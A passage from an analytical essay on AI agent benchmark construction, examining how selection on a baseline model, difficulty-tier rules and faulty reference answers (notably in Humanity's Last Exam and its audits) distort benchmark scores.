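C gains as much as A does on a new attempt, even though C wasn't used in the filter. Leaving the baseline out of the results, as Chen and colleagues do, therefore doesn't remove the advantage of its relatives. Some correlation is fair, because some questions are easier for every model and selecting those raises all the scores. The ranking is distorted only to the extent that models from one line have more in common with each other than with other models.

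Selecting on failure has the opposite effect, because a model's own vote then can't raise its score, as Li (2026) shows in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*. The ZPD Exam also selects on failure in the setting without tools, but V3.1 shows no obvious penalty there, since its score of 8.2% is in the middle of the field.

Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.1 with tools 1,000 candidate training questions, up to eight times each, which lets us estimate how consistent the agent is. It solved 295 at the first attempt, 65 more at the second, 40 more at the third and 32 more at the fourth. If it had a 29.5% chance of solving each question at every attempt, it would have solved about 650 within three attempts instead of 400. So V3.1 mostly solves the same questions each time.

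Let p now be the solve rate of an individual question. The share of questions first solved at attempt n is the average of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the averages of p³ and p⁴ follow from the published figures:

- average of p³ = 0.295 − 2(0.065) + 0.040 = 0.205
- average of p⁴ = 0.295 − 3(0.065) + 3(0.040) − 0.032 = 0.188

V3.1 would therefore solve about 205 of the questions three times in a row, and about 92% of those again on a fourth attempt (0.188/0.205). The estimate is rough, with a standard error of up to 8 points, and R1 may be less consistent than V3.1. Still, it suggests that R1 would have scored close to the leaders if Chen and colleagues had rerun it on the finished exam.

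### Is every point above the no-tool level due to tools?

No model scored above 11.3% without tools. Chen and colleagues conclude that any score above their threshold of 20 is "directly attributable" to an agent's ability to use tools. This is mostly right for the untrained models in the table. GPT-5 went from 11.3% without tools to 75.0% with them, and it can't have known many more of the answers in the second run than in the first.

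The threshold applies to models from 2025, and newer models may have learned the contents of the papers in training. As with Backtrader-Bench, one model's failure is little guarantee that the next will fail too. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could pick the right option only 20.4% of the time with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Answering without seeing the question is different from remembering a paper, though. If a future model could answer 40% of the ZPD Exam from memory, the tools would account for much less of a 60% score than the threshold implies.

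The claim is already doubtful for AgentFrontier-30B-A3B. Before it learned to use tools, it was trained further on 50 billion tokens of text, including 20 million questions and answers from the engine. This raised its exam score with tools from 91.4% to 93.4%. Both scores are far above the threshold, and Chen and colleagues credit the gain to stronger background knowledge. They don't report the trained model's score without tools, which would show how much more it knows.

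As in ToolGate, the gains may also come from the extra rounds that runs with tools allow. Chen and colleagues report that their model took just under four rounds per exam question and made about three tool calls, nearly all to Google Scholar or the page reader. It ran code only about once in 25 questions, so the exam mostly tests whether an agent can find and read the right paper.

The exam also can't show how much tools help on questions not selected for this purpose. V3.1 gains 84.9 points from tools on the exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by human experts, it gains 13.9 points, from 15.9% to 29.8%, according to DeepSeek.

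### One engine for training and testing

The engine that generated the exam also generated the training questions for AgentFrontier-30B-A3B. Chen and colleagues kept the source documents for the two strictly separate, so the model can't have learned the exam's answers from its training questions. But it could still have learned the engine's phrasing, the kinds of facts its questions cover and the length of its answers, which might have helped it on the exam.

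Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on several datasets, and their results can be used to test this. The table gives percentage scores with tools, before the extra training on text. TaskCraft, MegaScience and MiroVerse are other groups' datasets. "Engine, random" is a random sample of the engine's questions, and "engine, filtered" contains only those that passed the two-model rule.

| Training data | 8B, exam | 32B, exam | 30B-A3B, exam | 30B-A3B, Humanity's Last Exam |
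|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 10.2 |
| TaskCraft | 87.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 19.9 |
| MegaScience | 84.7 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 20.2 |
| MiroVerse | 84.5 | 87.7 | 86.7 | 19.6 |
| Engine, random | 85.1 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 20.9 |
| Engine, filtered | 86.8 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 25.7 |

The table shows no sign that practice on the engine's style helps much on the ZPD Exam, though scores near 90% leave little room for a lead there. TaskCraft beats the random engine questions for all three models and the filtered ones for two. The filtered questions have a much clearer lead on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions didn't come from the engine. The table doesn't cover the extra training on 50 billion tokens, which Chen and colleagues tried only with the engine's own data.

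Training on any of the datasets raised exam scores by about 40 points or more. V3.1 produced the worked solutions for the engine's questions and probably for the other datasets too, so all these Qwen models may have learned to search the way V3.1, a relative of the baseline, does. That would help them on questions the baseline can solve. Or they may just have needed practice with the tools. Chen and colleagues could find out by training a model on solutions from an agent outside the DeepSeek line.

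The large gains also weaken the case that a "reasoning bottleneck" explains scores between 20 and 60. Training on 12,000 or fewer worked solutions from any of the three public datasets raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 47.2% to about 90% on the exam, but left it at about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. The training seems to have taught the model much more about using the tools than about reasoning.

### The outside check

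AgentFrontier-30B-A3B, with both kinds of training, scored 28.6% on the 2,154 text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, up from 10.2% for the original model with tools. This is good evidence that the training works on questions that neither the engine nor the baseline helped to select. Chen and colleagues place it above OpenAI's Deep Research agent, which scored 26.6%, but they took that figure from OpenAI's report, so the conditions may differ.

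The result supports the model more than it supports the ZPD Exam. AgentFrontier-30B-A3B and V3.1 lead on both the ZPD Exam and Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests the ZPD Exam measures something real. But Claude 4 Sonnet, about seven points behind them on the ZPD Exam, scores 14.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, half as much as they do. WebSailor-72B, an open search agent, reaches the mastery zone with 62.1% on the ZPD Exam but scores 9.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. "Mastery" here means solving questions R1 could already solve reliably with tools.

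### An exam that can be regenerated

Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks written by experts are expensive and can't keep up with the models. Their pipeline can produce a new exam, using a stronger baseline and newer papers, whenever models improve. They estimate that a verified training question costs about $0.78. Exam questions probably cost more because the rule is stricter, but even at ten times that price, 1,024 of them would cost about $8,000. Using new papers would also address the problem of answers that models have learned in training or that have leaked onto the web.

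They also call the exam resistant to saturation, which is harder to accept. The rule admits only questions that the baseline solves every time with tools, so the baseline could solve nearly all of each new edition from the start, and any stronger agent probably could too. Two models already scored above 93% on the first edition when it came out, and the 0.3-point gap between them amounts to three questions. The exam is better suited to telling weak tool users from competent ones.

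A looser upper limit would leave more room for scores to improve. A training question needs only one success in three attempts to qualify, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, after training on the engine's data, solved 21.7% of a held-out sample of these questions at the first attempt. It scored 91.4% on the exam. The two sets come from different documents, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the selection rule.

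Scores from different editions wouldn't be comparable either, unless Chen and colleagues reran the older models or kept some questions from one edition to the next. A new baseline could also change the ranking even if no model had changed, because each edition may favour the model family that set its limits. They could measure this now by filtering the same candidates once with R1 and once with Claude 4 Sonnet, then checking whether V3.1 still comes out ahead on both exams.

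## OpenSciToolBench and AutoSciBench: how questions get their difficulty tiers

The ZPD Exam admits only one kind of question, so it needs no tiers. Many other benchmarks keep questions of varying difficulty and label each one, for example as easy, medium or hard. Benchmark builders often choose the label by counting the tools a question should need, accepting the label of the model that wrote it, counting how often an agent solves it, or asking a model to rate its difficulty. The label could instead record the weakest tool setting in which a model solves the question. These rules measure different things, so the same question can end up in different tiers under different rules.

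### Counting the planned tools

OpenSciToolBench has 900 science questions in four levels. *SciToolAgent-Evo* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built it from about 500 tools in biology, chemistry and materials science. The pipeline picks a small group of tools whose inputs and outputs fit together. GPT-5.1 then chooses a path through the group and writes a question that should need those tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks the question and the path. Three people then make further checks, including whether the question suits its level. They approved 85.7% of the questions they reviewed.

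The last column gives the percentage of correct answers from Tang and colleagues' own agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini.

| Level | Planned tools | Average | Questions | What the question contains | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1.57 | 262 | A tool's name or a clear hint | 83.5 |
| 2 | 2–4 | 2.26 | 238 | A property to find or compare | 75.3 |
| 3 | 3–6 | 3.68 | 213 | Several candidates and conditions | 56.3 |
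| 4 | 5–10 | 5.21 | 187 | An open research goal | 32.9 |

The levels overlap in the number of tools their questions need. Based on the averages, about 149 Level 1 questions must need two tools. Level 2 questions need at least two and average only 2.26, so at least 176 of them need exactly two. The level of these 300-odd questions depends mainly on whether the wording makes the required tool obvious (Level 1) or mentions only the property (Level 2). At least 150 of the 187 Level 4 questions need exactly five tools, which is also within the range for Level 3, so Level 4 is narrower than "5–10" suggests.

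Tang and colleagues tried seven ways of running an agent on each of two models, and accuracy fell with every level in all 14 cases. Some of that drop would occur with any longer path, since the agent has more chances to go wrong. If it gets each tool right with probability r, it gets n tools right with probability rⁿ. A score of 83.5% at Level 1 implies that r is about 0.89, which predicts 77% for Level 2, 66% for Level 3 and 55% for Level 4. The Level 2 prediction is close, but the actual score at Level 4 is 33%. By this rough estimate, path length explains only a little over half of the total drop. Vaguer wording and extra conditions probably explain much of the rest.

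It's less clear whether a question needs all the tools in its reference plan. An agent that found a shorter route should sometimes answer correctly without matching that plan, but in every comparison, plans matched the reference slightly more often than answers were correct. The weakest combination scored only 6.1% at Level 4, although guessing on the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions should have earned it about 14%. Perhaps an answer counted only if the tools matched the plan. If so, we couldn't tell from the scores whether a five-tool question can be solved with two.

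SciToolEval, the test set for an earlier agent called SciToolAgent, has a simpler split. Level 1 has 152 questions that need one tool, and Level 2 has 379 that need several. The levels don't overlap, but Level 2 groups two-tool questions with ones that need many more tools. "Level 2" also means something different here, so readers can't compare the two benchmarks level by level.

### Accepting the writer's label

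*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) also sets target numbers of tool calls, but no one checks whether the questions meet them. The benchmark tests whether agents can analyse data files with 100 fixed tools and without running their own code, a restriction meant to protect sensitive data. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the questions, aiming for up to three tool calls in an easy question, at least four in a medium one and at least ten in a hard one. It also writes out a solution, but K and colleagues use this only to guide the model. The difficulty label Gemini gives a question becomes its final tier.

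K and colleagues check the answers by having five models each write a Python program for every question. They keep a question only if at least four programs work and all the working ones return the same answer. This filter removed 18% of the easy candidates, 35% of the medium ones and 46% of the hard ones, leaving 484, 369 and 1,210 questions respectively. The hard tier therefore consists of questions that several models could already solve with code, and it probably lacks some of the hardest candidates.

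Even so, the labels predict difficulty well for most of the 15 models tested. The strongest, gpt-oss-120b, solved 97.3% of the easy questions, 89.2% of the medium ones and 69.6% of the hard ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 65.5%, 17.1% and 7.5%. Qwen3-8B, however, did slightly better on medium questions than on easy ones.

The number of calls depends on the model as well as the question. On hard questions, gpt-oss-120b averaged 14.6 successful calls, while Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 11.7 and was almost as accurate, at 67.5%. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 8.7, below the ten that the label implies, although it gave up on 27% of the questions.

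The label also sets how many turns agents get: up to 20 for an easy question, 30 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. Even with 40, gpt-oss-120b ran out of turns on 15% of the hard questions. If Gemini mistakenly labels a question that needs many turns as easy, agents get 20 turns instead of 40 and may fail for that reason alone.

### Counting successful attempts

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's results to set each task's tier. Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol writes a task in computational biology, materials science or clinical imaging, with data files and a reference answer. The same model then attempts the task three times without seeing the answer.

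The same model also acts as the judge. It reads the attempts and first decides whether the task is verifiable, meaning that the question and files support one best method and one exact answer. It is told to treat a wrong answer from a crude shortcut as the agent's failure, not as a sign that the task is ambiguous. A verifiable task is easy if every attempt succeeds, moderate if only some do, and hard if none do. The judge leaves out attempts that failed for technical reasons and counts a timeout as a success if the agent had essentially reached the answer.

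If a task isn't both verifiable and hard, the model revises it and the process starts again, for up to ten rounds. In one task, an agent had to count original molecules from their barcodes. In the first version, counting the distinct barcodes was enough. The revised data contained sequencing errors, so one molecule could appear under several barcodes. All three attempts then counted the errors as extra molecules, so the task qualified as hard.

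With only three attempts, a task's label depends partly on chance. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the label is easy with probability p³ and hard with probability (1 − p)³. A task it solves half the time has a 12.5% chance of being labeled easy and the same chance of being labeled hard. Repeating the test until the agent fails, as in InfoMosaic-Bench, makes a chance failure more likely. If ten rounds left such a task no harder, it would still have a 74% chance of being labeled hard at least once.

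The published scores suggest that luck plays a part in which tasks are rated hard. In a materials-science trial of the full method, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 35.0% of attempts, and half the tasks were rated hard. On the finished materials benchmark, it scored 62.0%. If these are mostly the same tasks, it could often solve many that looked hard during construction. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.9% of the tasks in its own benchmark, a high score given that the pipeline was designed to make it fail. But some of those tasks never reached the hard tier, so a breakdown of the scores by tier would be a better test.

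### Asking a judge

Repeated attempts are harder to use when there is no single correct answer. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark by the MiroMind Team, has 100 tasks that call for a long research report. Of these, 65 are based on real user needs and are tiered as easy, medium or hard according to the strategy a model used to rewrite them. The other 35 come from an automated pipeline with a rating judge.

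That pipeline started with 180 queries about current topics and kept the 152 for which a web search returned at least three results from at least two sites. A model then read each remaining query and estimated whether answering it required outside sources and further investigation. The pipeline kept the 96 queries for which the model's confidence was at least 0.7. This score is used only to decide whether a query stays in, but a benchmark builder could add more cutoffs to sort queries into tiers.

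The next filter gives some idea of how accurate the ratings were. A model answered each of the 96 queries without searching, and another model call assessed the answer. A query passed only if the answer was poor enough and search was judged necessary. Only 50 passed, so the filter rejected nearly half of the queries that the rating judge had approved. This doesn't prove that the rating judge was wrong, because the second assessment had no reference answer and may have scored fluent but outdated answers too highly.

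People then chose 35 of the 50. Annotators later judged 90% of a sample of the automated queries to be valid. The sample had already passed all the filters, so this result provides little evidence about the rating judge by itself.

### One question under four rules

One of InData's published hard questions concerns a file on water use. The agent must remove every row with a groundwater depletion rate more than two standard deviations above the mean, then keep only the countries where rainfall in 2018 was below the median. From the remaining 2018 data, it divides the 90th percentile of agricultural water use by the 10th percentile of industrial use.

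With small tools like InData's, this takes about a dozen calls to about nine different tools: four calls to work out the cutoff, three to filter rows, one for the median, two for the percentiles, one to divide and one to report the answer. An agent with a Python interpreter needs only one short program.

| Rule | With the small tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Planned tools, on OpenSciToolBench's scale | Level 4 if only different tools count, off the scale if every call counts | Level 1 |
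| Writer's label, as in InData | Hard | Hard, unless someone relabels it |
| Three attempts, as in AutoSciBench | Probably moderate for gpt-oss-120b and hard for Qwen3-1.7B | Probably easy for gpt-oss-120b |
| Rating judge, as in MiroEval | In or out, with no tier | In or out, with no tier |

The third row assumes that the question is typical of InData's hard tier and that attempts are independent. gpt-oss-120b has a 69.6% chance of success on each attempt, so it would have mixed results in three attempts about 63% of the time. With Python, its chance is 94.0%, so it would succeed all three times about 83% of the time. With the small tools, Qwen3-1.7B would fail all three attempts about 79% of the time.

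AutoSciBench's judge might also refuse to give the question a tier, because the wording doesn't quite specify whether to take the rainfall median before or after removing rows. The programs that InData used to check the answer agreed, but models can share an interpretation that the question doesn't strictly require. The verdict of MiroEval's judge is also hard to predict, because no model can have learned the file's contents in training, but an agent that has the file doesn't need to do any research.

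### What moves a question to another tier

When ranges overlap, a small change in wording can change a question's level. For example, naming the tool in a two-tool question from OpenSciToolBench's Level 2 could move it to Level 1, even though the work stays the same.

Rewording a question can also change its difficulty without changing its label. K and colleagues made small edits to InData's hard questions, such as writing "patient age" for a column called "patient_age". An agent can recover by looking up the column names, which takes one or two extra calls. Accuracy for gpt-oss-120b still fell from 69.6% to 61.0%, but all of these questions would remain hard under InData's rule.

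A more powerful tool can reduce the number of calls a question needs. InData's tools each do one simple operation because K and colleagues asked for tools like that, so the high call counts are partly a result of how they built the toolset. When gpt-oss-120b could write Python instead, the gap between its easy and hard scores shrank from 27.7 percentage points to 4.8. The comparison favors Python, as K and colleagues acknowledge, because every question had already passed a filter based on Python solutions. But the filter probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since one program replaces a dozen calls here.

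Stronger models also move questions down. Kim and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 19.5 points on the tasks Opus 4.8 had written, and that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.1 points on Sol's tasks. They take this as a sign of how quickly a fixed benchmark can become easier as agents improve. The full results suggest another cause. The table gives average accuracy across the three fields.

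| Model | Tasks by Opus 4.8 (%) | Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8 | 94.0 |

On Sol's tasks, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 6.6 points. On Opus 4.8's tasks, GPT-6 Astra leads Sol by 3.3 points. The newer model's lead is therefore two to five times as large when the older model's failures helped shape the tasks. The two sets also differ in other ways, including how much room they leave for improvement, but this selection could account for most of the apparent drift.

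GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol and scores lower on the tasks selected with Opus 4.8, but it scores 5.8 points higher than Sol on the tasks selected with Sol. As in Backtrader-Bench, difficulty is relative to the model used to select the tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark with newer agents. That would make it harder again, but the new tiers would have the same bias against whichever model was used to set them.

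### Whether the tiers hold up without tools

Some benchmark builders set difficulty tiers when they design the questions, then test those tiers. When2Tool, the benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, makes each type of task harder in a controlled way. For example, easy arithmetic uses numbers up to 40, while hard arithmetic uses numbers in the billions or trillions. Easy history questions are about famous events, and hard ones are about invented events that no model can have read about.

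In a May 2026 test of 2,700 tasks, six models without tools averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium and 15.5% on hard. Each model's scores followed the same order, which is good evidence that the tiers rank the tasks sensibly.

But the models behind these averages differed widely. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37.0% of the easy tasks, while Qwen3-32B solved 69.1% of the medium ones, so medium tasks were about as hard for Qwen3-32B as easy tasks were for the average model. A "medium" label alone doesn't show whether a particular model will need a tool.

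Hard tasks may also become easier at different rates. Better models still won't be able to give the date of an invented treaty unless the answers leak into their training data, but they may well improve at arithmetic. A few published examples already look too easy for their tier. One hard task is to factorise 8191, a well-known prime, and another is to count the steps in the Collatz sequence that starts at 27, a standard textbook example. The numbers or loops are long enough to meet the design rule, but a model may have memorised the answers.

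*AgentJudgeBench* checks more directly whether neighbouring tiers differ. It has three versions of each request for tool calls, and the harder versions are vaguer but require the same calls. When validators compared the versions, they unanimously confirmed that hard was harder than medium for 93.9% of the records, but that medium was harder than easy for only 58.1%. Many of the medium versions were just paraphrases, so the three labels may represent only two clear levels of difficulty. *AgentJudgeBench* advises against treating the medium tier as a calibrated midpoint.

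### How well models rate and grade

Models can be very poor at estimating difficulty from the text alone. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. Its labels matched the site's on 37.75% of the problems, while random guessing would match about 33%. It labelled 321 of the 385 hard problems easy and only 21 hard.

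A simpler machine-learning model, LightGBM, reached 86%. The comparison is unfair because LightGBM was also given the limits on input size and the share of submissions that had succeeded, while Tabib and Deedar removed such numbers from GPT-4o's prompts. The success rate is itself a measure of difficulty, based on many people's attempts. The result shows that a few facts about a problem and past results can be much more useful for judging its difficulty than its description.

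Tabib and Deedar also had GPT-4o write 385 new problems that were supposed to be hard and then label them in a separate step. It called 384 of them medium and one hard. This matters for InData's rule, because it means that the difficulty a model aims for and the difficulty it later perceives can be quite different. InData gave its writer a more concrete target, a number of tool calls, which may be why its labels work better. (The figures 385 and 21 each turn up in both of Tabib and Deedar's experiments with different meanings, which may be a coincidence or a reporting error.)

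GPT-4o is also an old model now, but newer models don't necessarily err in the same direction. In QuantumBench, the GPT-5 model rated physics questions as harder than experts did. A benchmark builder therefore can't correct the ratings by moving every question up a tier.

Grading errors can also distort tiers. In *AgentJudgeBench*, six judges graded the tool calls of five agents, and a fixed program scored the same calls. In all 30 pairs of judge and agent, the judge agreed with the program less often as difficulty rose. For example, when QwQ-32B judged Llama 3.3 70B with the correct calls for reference, it agreed with the program 96.6% of the time on easy requests and 87.5% on hard ones. Without the correct calls, the figures were 95.6% and 84.4%.

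*AgentJudgeBench* summarises agreement on hard requests without a reference as 77–82%, but individual pairs range from 69.0% to 84.6%. The program is also an imperfect standard, since it agreed with a human annotator on 92.7% of the scores in a sample of 120 hard records, but on only 82.5% of the scores for tool-call arguments.

If a judge wrongly rejects 15% of correct answers, an agent that always solves a question will get three correct grades in a row only 61% of the time. The rest of the time, the question will usually count as moderate. If judges make more mistakes on harder questions, those questions will look even harder than they are. AutoSciBench mostly avoids this problem because it requires an exact match with the reference answer and uses the judge only for timeouts.

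Deciding whether a task is verifiable still requires judgment. AutoSciBench's judge sees the reference answer and the construction plan when deciding. Kim and colleagues later had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rate the finished tasks without seeing either. On a 1-to-5 scale for verifiability, Opus's materials tasks scored 3.49, compared with 4.76 for questions in the existing human-made benchmark. In computational biology, Opus's tasks scored higher than the human-made ones, but still only 3.08. Some tasks in the hard tier may therefore be hard partly because their target is unclear.

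### What a label should record

Planned tool counts are worth keeping because they describe the work a question requires and don't change when a new model comes out. It is useful for a developer to know that an agent does well on two-tool questions and badly on five-tool ones. Labeling a question's difficulty takes its writer little extra effort, and InData shows that the label can predict scores when the writer has a concrete target.

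Of the four rules, repeated attempts are the best measure of a question's difficulty because only they test an agent on the question. They are also expensive: AutoSciBench cost between $22 and $114 per question, depending on the field and the model, and the attempts made up roughly a quarter to half of that. A rating judge is much cheaper and can handle open-ended queries, but the evidence so far supports using it only for a first sort.

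A one-word label such as "hard" omits most of what a builder needs to interpret these results. A label based on a planned number of tool calls should list the tools, state whether repeated calls count, and give the number of calls that agents actually made. A label based on attempts should give the model and its version, the date, the available tools, the turn and time limits, and the number of successes. Instead of "hard", it might read "gpt-oss-120b, InData's 100 tools, 40 turns, 0 of 3 correct". A label based on a rating should give the judge, its instructions and its score. *MiroEval* already does part of this by storing the judge's confidence and the quality of the closed-book answer with each automated query.

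The raw number of successes is especially useful because AutoSciBench counts both one success in three attempts and two in three as moderate, although they suggest quite different solve rates. If the counts and settings are recorded, other researchers can apply their own cutoffs. They can also repeat the attempts with both a newer model and an unrelated one to see whether a question has become easier or was hard mainly for the model used to set its tier.

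## Humanity's Last Exam: telling hard questions from wrong ones

A question can also look hard because its reference answer is wrong. Models that answer it correctly are then marked wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions models fail will keep it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the set of expert-written questions that Chen and colleagues used as an outside check on their agent.

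### How the exam chose its questions

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), specialists from many fields submitted questions with reference answers. The submission system tested each question on leading models without tools, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for every question and adding o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only ones. A short-answer question passed if all the models got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

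The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human reviewers then cut these down in two rounds. The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* had 3,000 questions, and later removals left 2,500. Reviewers didn't have to check a question's rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for an advanced question outside their own field.

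After the exam's release, Scale AI offered a bounty on its *Humanity's Last Exam Results* page to people who reported major errors. Phan and colleagues also looked for questions that models answered correctly only with search, and removed the ones that people could easily look up. ToolGate and the ZPD Exam keep this kind of question. Removing them is reasonable because Phan and colleagues want to test what a model knows and can work out. But success with search is some evidence that a question is sound, so this step removes questions that are more likely than most to be sound.

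### Scores with and without tools

Newer models score far above the level the filter allowed. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the text-only questions without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 33.4%. Stronger models have come out since. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the original exam as a legacy test, and its main index uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that models answer without tools.

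Tools nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.1's score, but published results are hard to compare. Zoom created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because Scale AI's official leaderboard focuses on models without tools. Zoom also warns that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part.

### Why the filter collects mistakes

Suppose specialists submit 2,000 questions and 5% of the reference answers are wrong, leaving 1,900 sound questions and 100 faulty ones. The screening models match 80% of the sound answers but only 5% of the wrong ones, since a model will rarely make the same mistake as the writer. The filter keeps the questions whose reference answers the models don't match, which are 380 sound questions and 95 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to 20% of the benchmark.

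In general, if w is the share of wrong reference answers, a the share of sound answers that the models match and b the share of wrong ones they match, the faulty share after filtering is

w(1 − b) / [w(1 − b) + (1 − w)(1 − a)].

Better screening models increase the share of faulty questions. If they match 95% of the sound answers, only 95 sound questions are left alongside the 95 faulty ones, and half the benchmark is faulty. Removing questions that a search can answer also increases the share. If this removes a quarter of the 380 sound questions, the faulty share rises from 20% to 25%.

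A low initial error rate could have become much higher among the questions that went to reviewers. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts HLE reports had a wrong reference answer and no model ever matched one, all 3,500 would have passed, making up 27% of the 13,000 questions reviewers received. This estimate is rough because the attempts probably include many versions of the same question.

Good human review can reduce the share of faulty questions. If reviewers catch half of the 95 faulty questions and wrongly reject none of the sound ones, the faulty share falls from 20% to about 11%, but reviewers with five minutes per question may catch fewer than half.

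### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse develops AI agents that search scientific literature. It noticed errors in HLE's biology and chemistry questions while testing its agents on them, and published an audit in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the method. The audit covered 321 text-only questions. An agent called Crow, based on FutureHouse's PaperQA2 system, compared the official answers with published research, and independent experts also assessed the answers. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one read the question.

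FutureHouse reports that 29% of the answers are contradicted, plus or minus 3.7 points, according to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Whether the individual verdicts are right matters more than that margin, and the post reproduces three questions that help readers judge them.

One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which only about five atoms have ever been made. FutureHouse objects that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't include it. Someone seems to have made the question wrong while trying to make it tricky enough to defeat a model. FutureHouse blames the incentive to write questions that models fail.

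Another question is how long a single-dose ampule may be used after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as setting a one-hour limit for vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately.

The third concerns what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the official answer is nectar. FutureHouse found papers reporting nectar in the diets of related insects but none for snakeflies. It concedes that the work mentioned in the question's rationale may exist. This case is much weaker than the other two because failing to find a record isn't the same as finding evidence against the answer.

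### The exam authors' reply

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper with their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider closer to what FutureHouse did. For the whole public exam, they estimate disagreement at 15.4%.

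The difference between 18% and 25% shows how easily an audit can overcount. Suppose 18 of every 100 questions are faulty and reviewers flag all of them. If a lone dissenter wrongly objects to just seven of the other 82, or about 9%, the total rises to 25. So FutureHouse's 29% may well be too high.

Phan and colleagues also argue that experts often disagree on difficult subjects, especially in medicine. That's true, but it's only a partial defence, because they had told reviewers that every question should have an "objectively correct, univocal answer". A question that specialists dispute doesn't meet that standard, even if the official answer is right. They have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update with corrections and new questions.

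### A literature agent as a judge of correctness

Crow has to check whether the reference answer is correct, whereas a grading judge treats it as correct. This requires evidence from outside the question, and Crow can use only what its search finds.

A specialist may know an answer from an unpublished experiment, an old monograph or a paywalled journal. If Crow can't access the source, it can't confirm a correct answer and may find a more accessible paper that seems to contradict it. The search index therefore affects which answers look wrong, just as it affected which BrowseComp questions looked hard.

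FutureHouse released 149 of the 321 audited questions (46%) as a "Gold" subset. If Phan and colleagues' 18% is about right, some 263 of the 321 were sound, so the subset leaves out at least 114 sound questions. With FutureHouse's own 29%, it leaves out at least 79. Many of these were presumably in the "nuanced" group, and some may be poor exam questions even though their answers are defensible. But others may have been left out only because the evidence for their answers is hard to find.

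This can still be worthwhile for someone who wants a clean test. Suppose 20% of the 321 questions are faulty, and a judge approves 60% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. About 160 questions remain, of which only 4% are faulty. However, the sound questions that remain are no longer a representative sample. They lean towards facts that a literature search can document, which suits agents that search the literature, including FutureHouse's own.

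Scores on the Gold subset don't suggest it is easy. *SciResearcher* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 without tools solved 13.4% of the subset (20 questions), no better than its 15.9% on the whole exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 18.8% without tools, and OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved 22.8% with tools. The subset has only 149 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

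The human experts make up for some of Crow's weaknesses. They can notice that a paper concerns a different species or dose, and they may know the source that Crow missed. For the ampule question, FutureHouse traced the official one-hour answer to a slide in a presentation, and says research agents often repeat that answer because of the slide. An agent working alone could therefore have approved the question. Rejecting it took a careful reading of the standard, backed by an expert.

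How many of Crow's mistakes the experts can correct depends on what they see. If they review only the answers that Crow disputes, they will miss the wrong answers that it accepts. If they start from Crow's evidence, they may judge it well but not look for what is missing. And if a question needs approval from both Crow and a person, as FutureHouse's description of the subset as "AI and human validated" may imply, an expert who knows that the answer is right can't keep a question that Crow rejects. FutureHouse could measure these effects by giving experts a random sample of questions to solve before they see either the official answer or Crow's report.

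### HLE-Verified: repairing the exam

Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first assessed each problem, answer and rationale. Several models also tried each question, with eight samples, to show where their answers conflicted with the official one. An internal team then accepted a question unchanged only if it had no doubts about the problem or the answer, and 668 questions passed.

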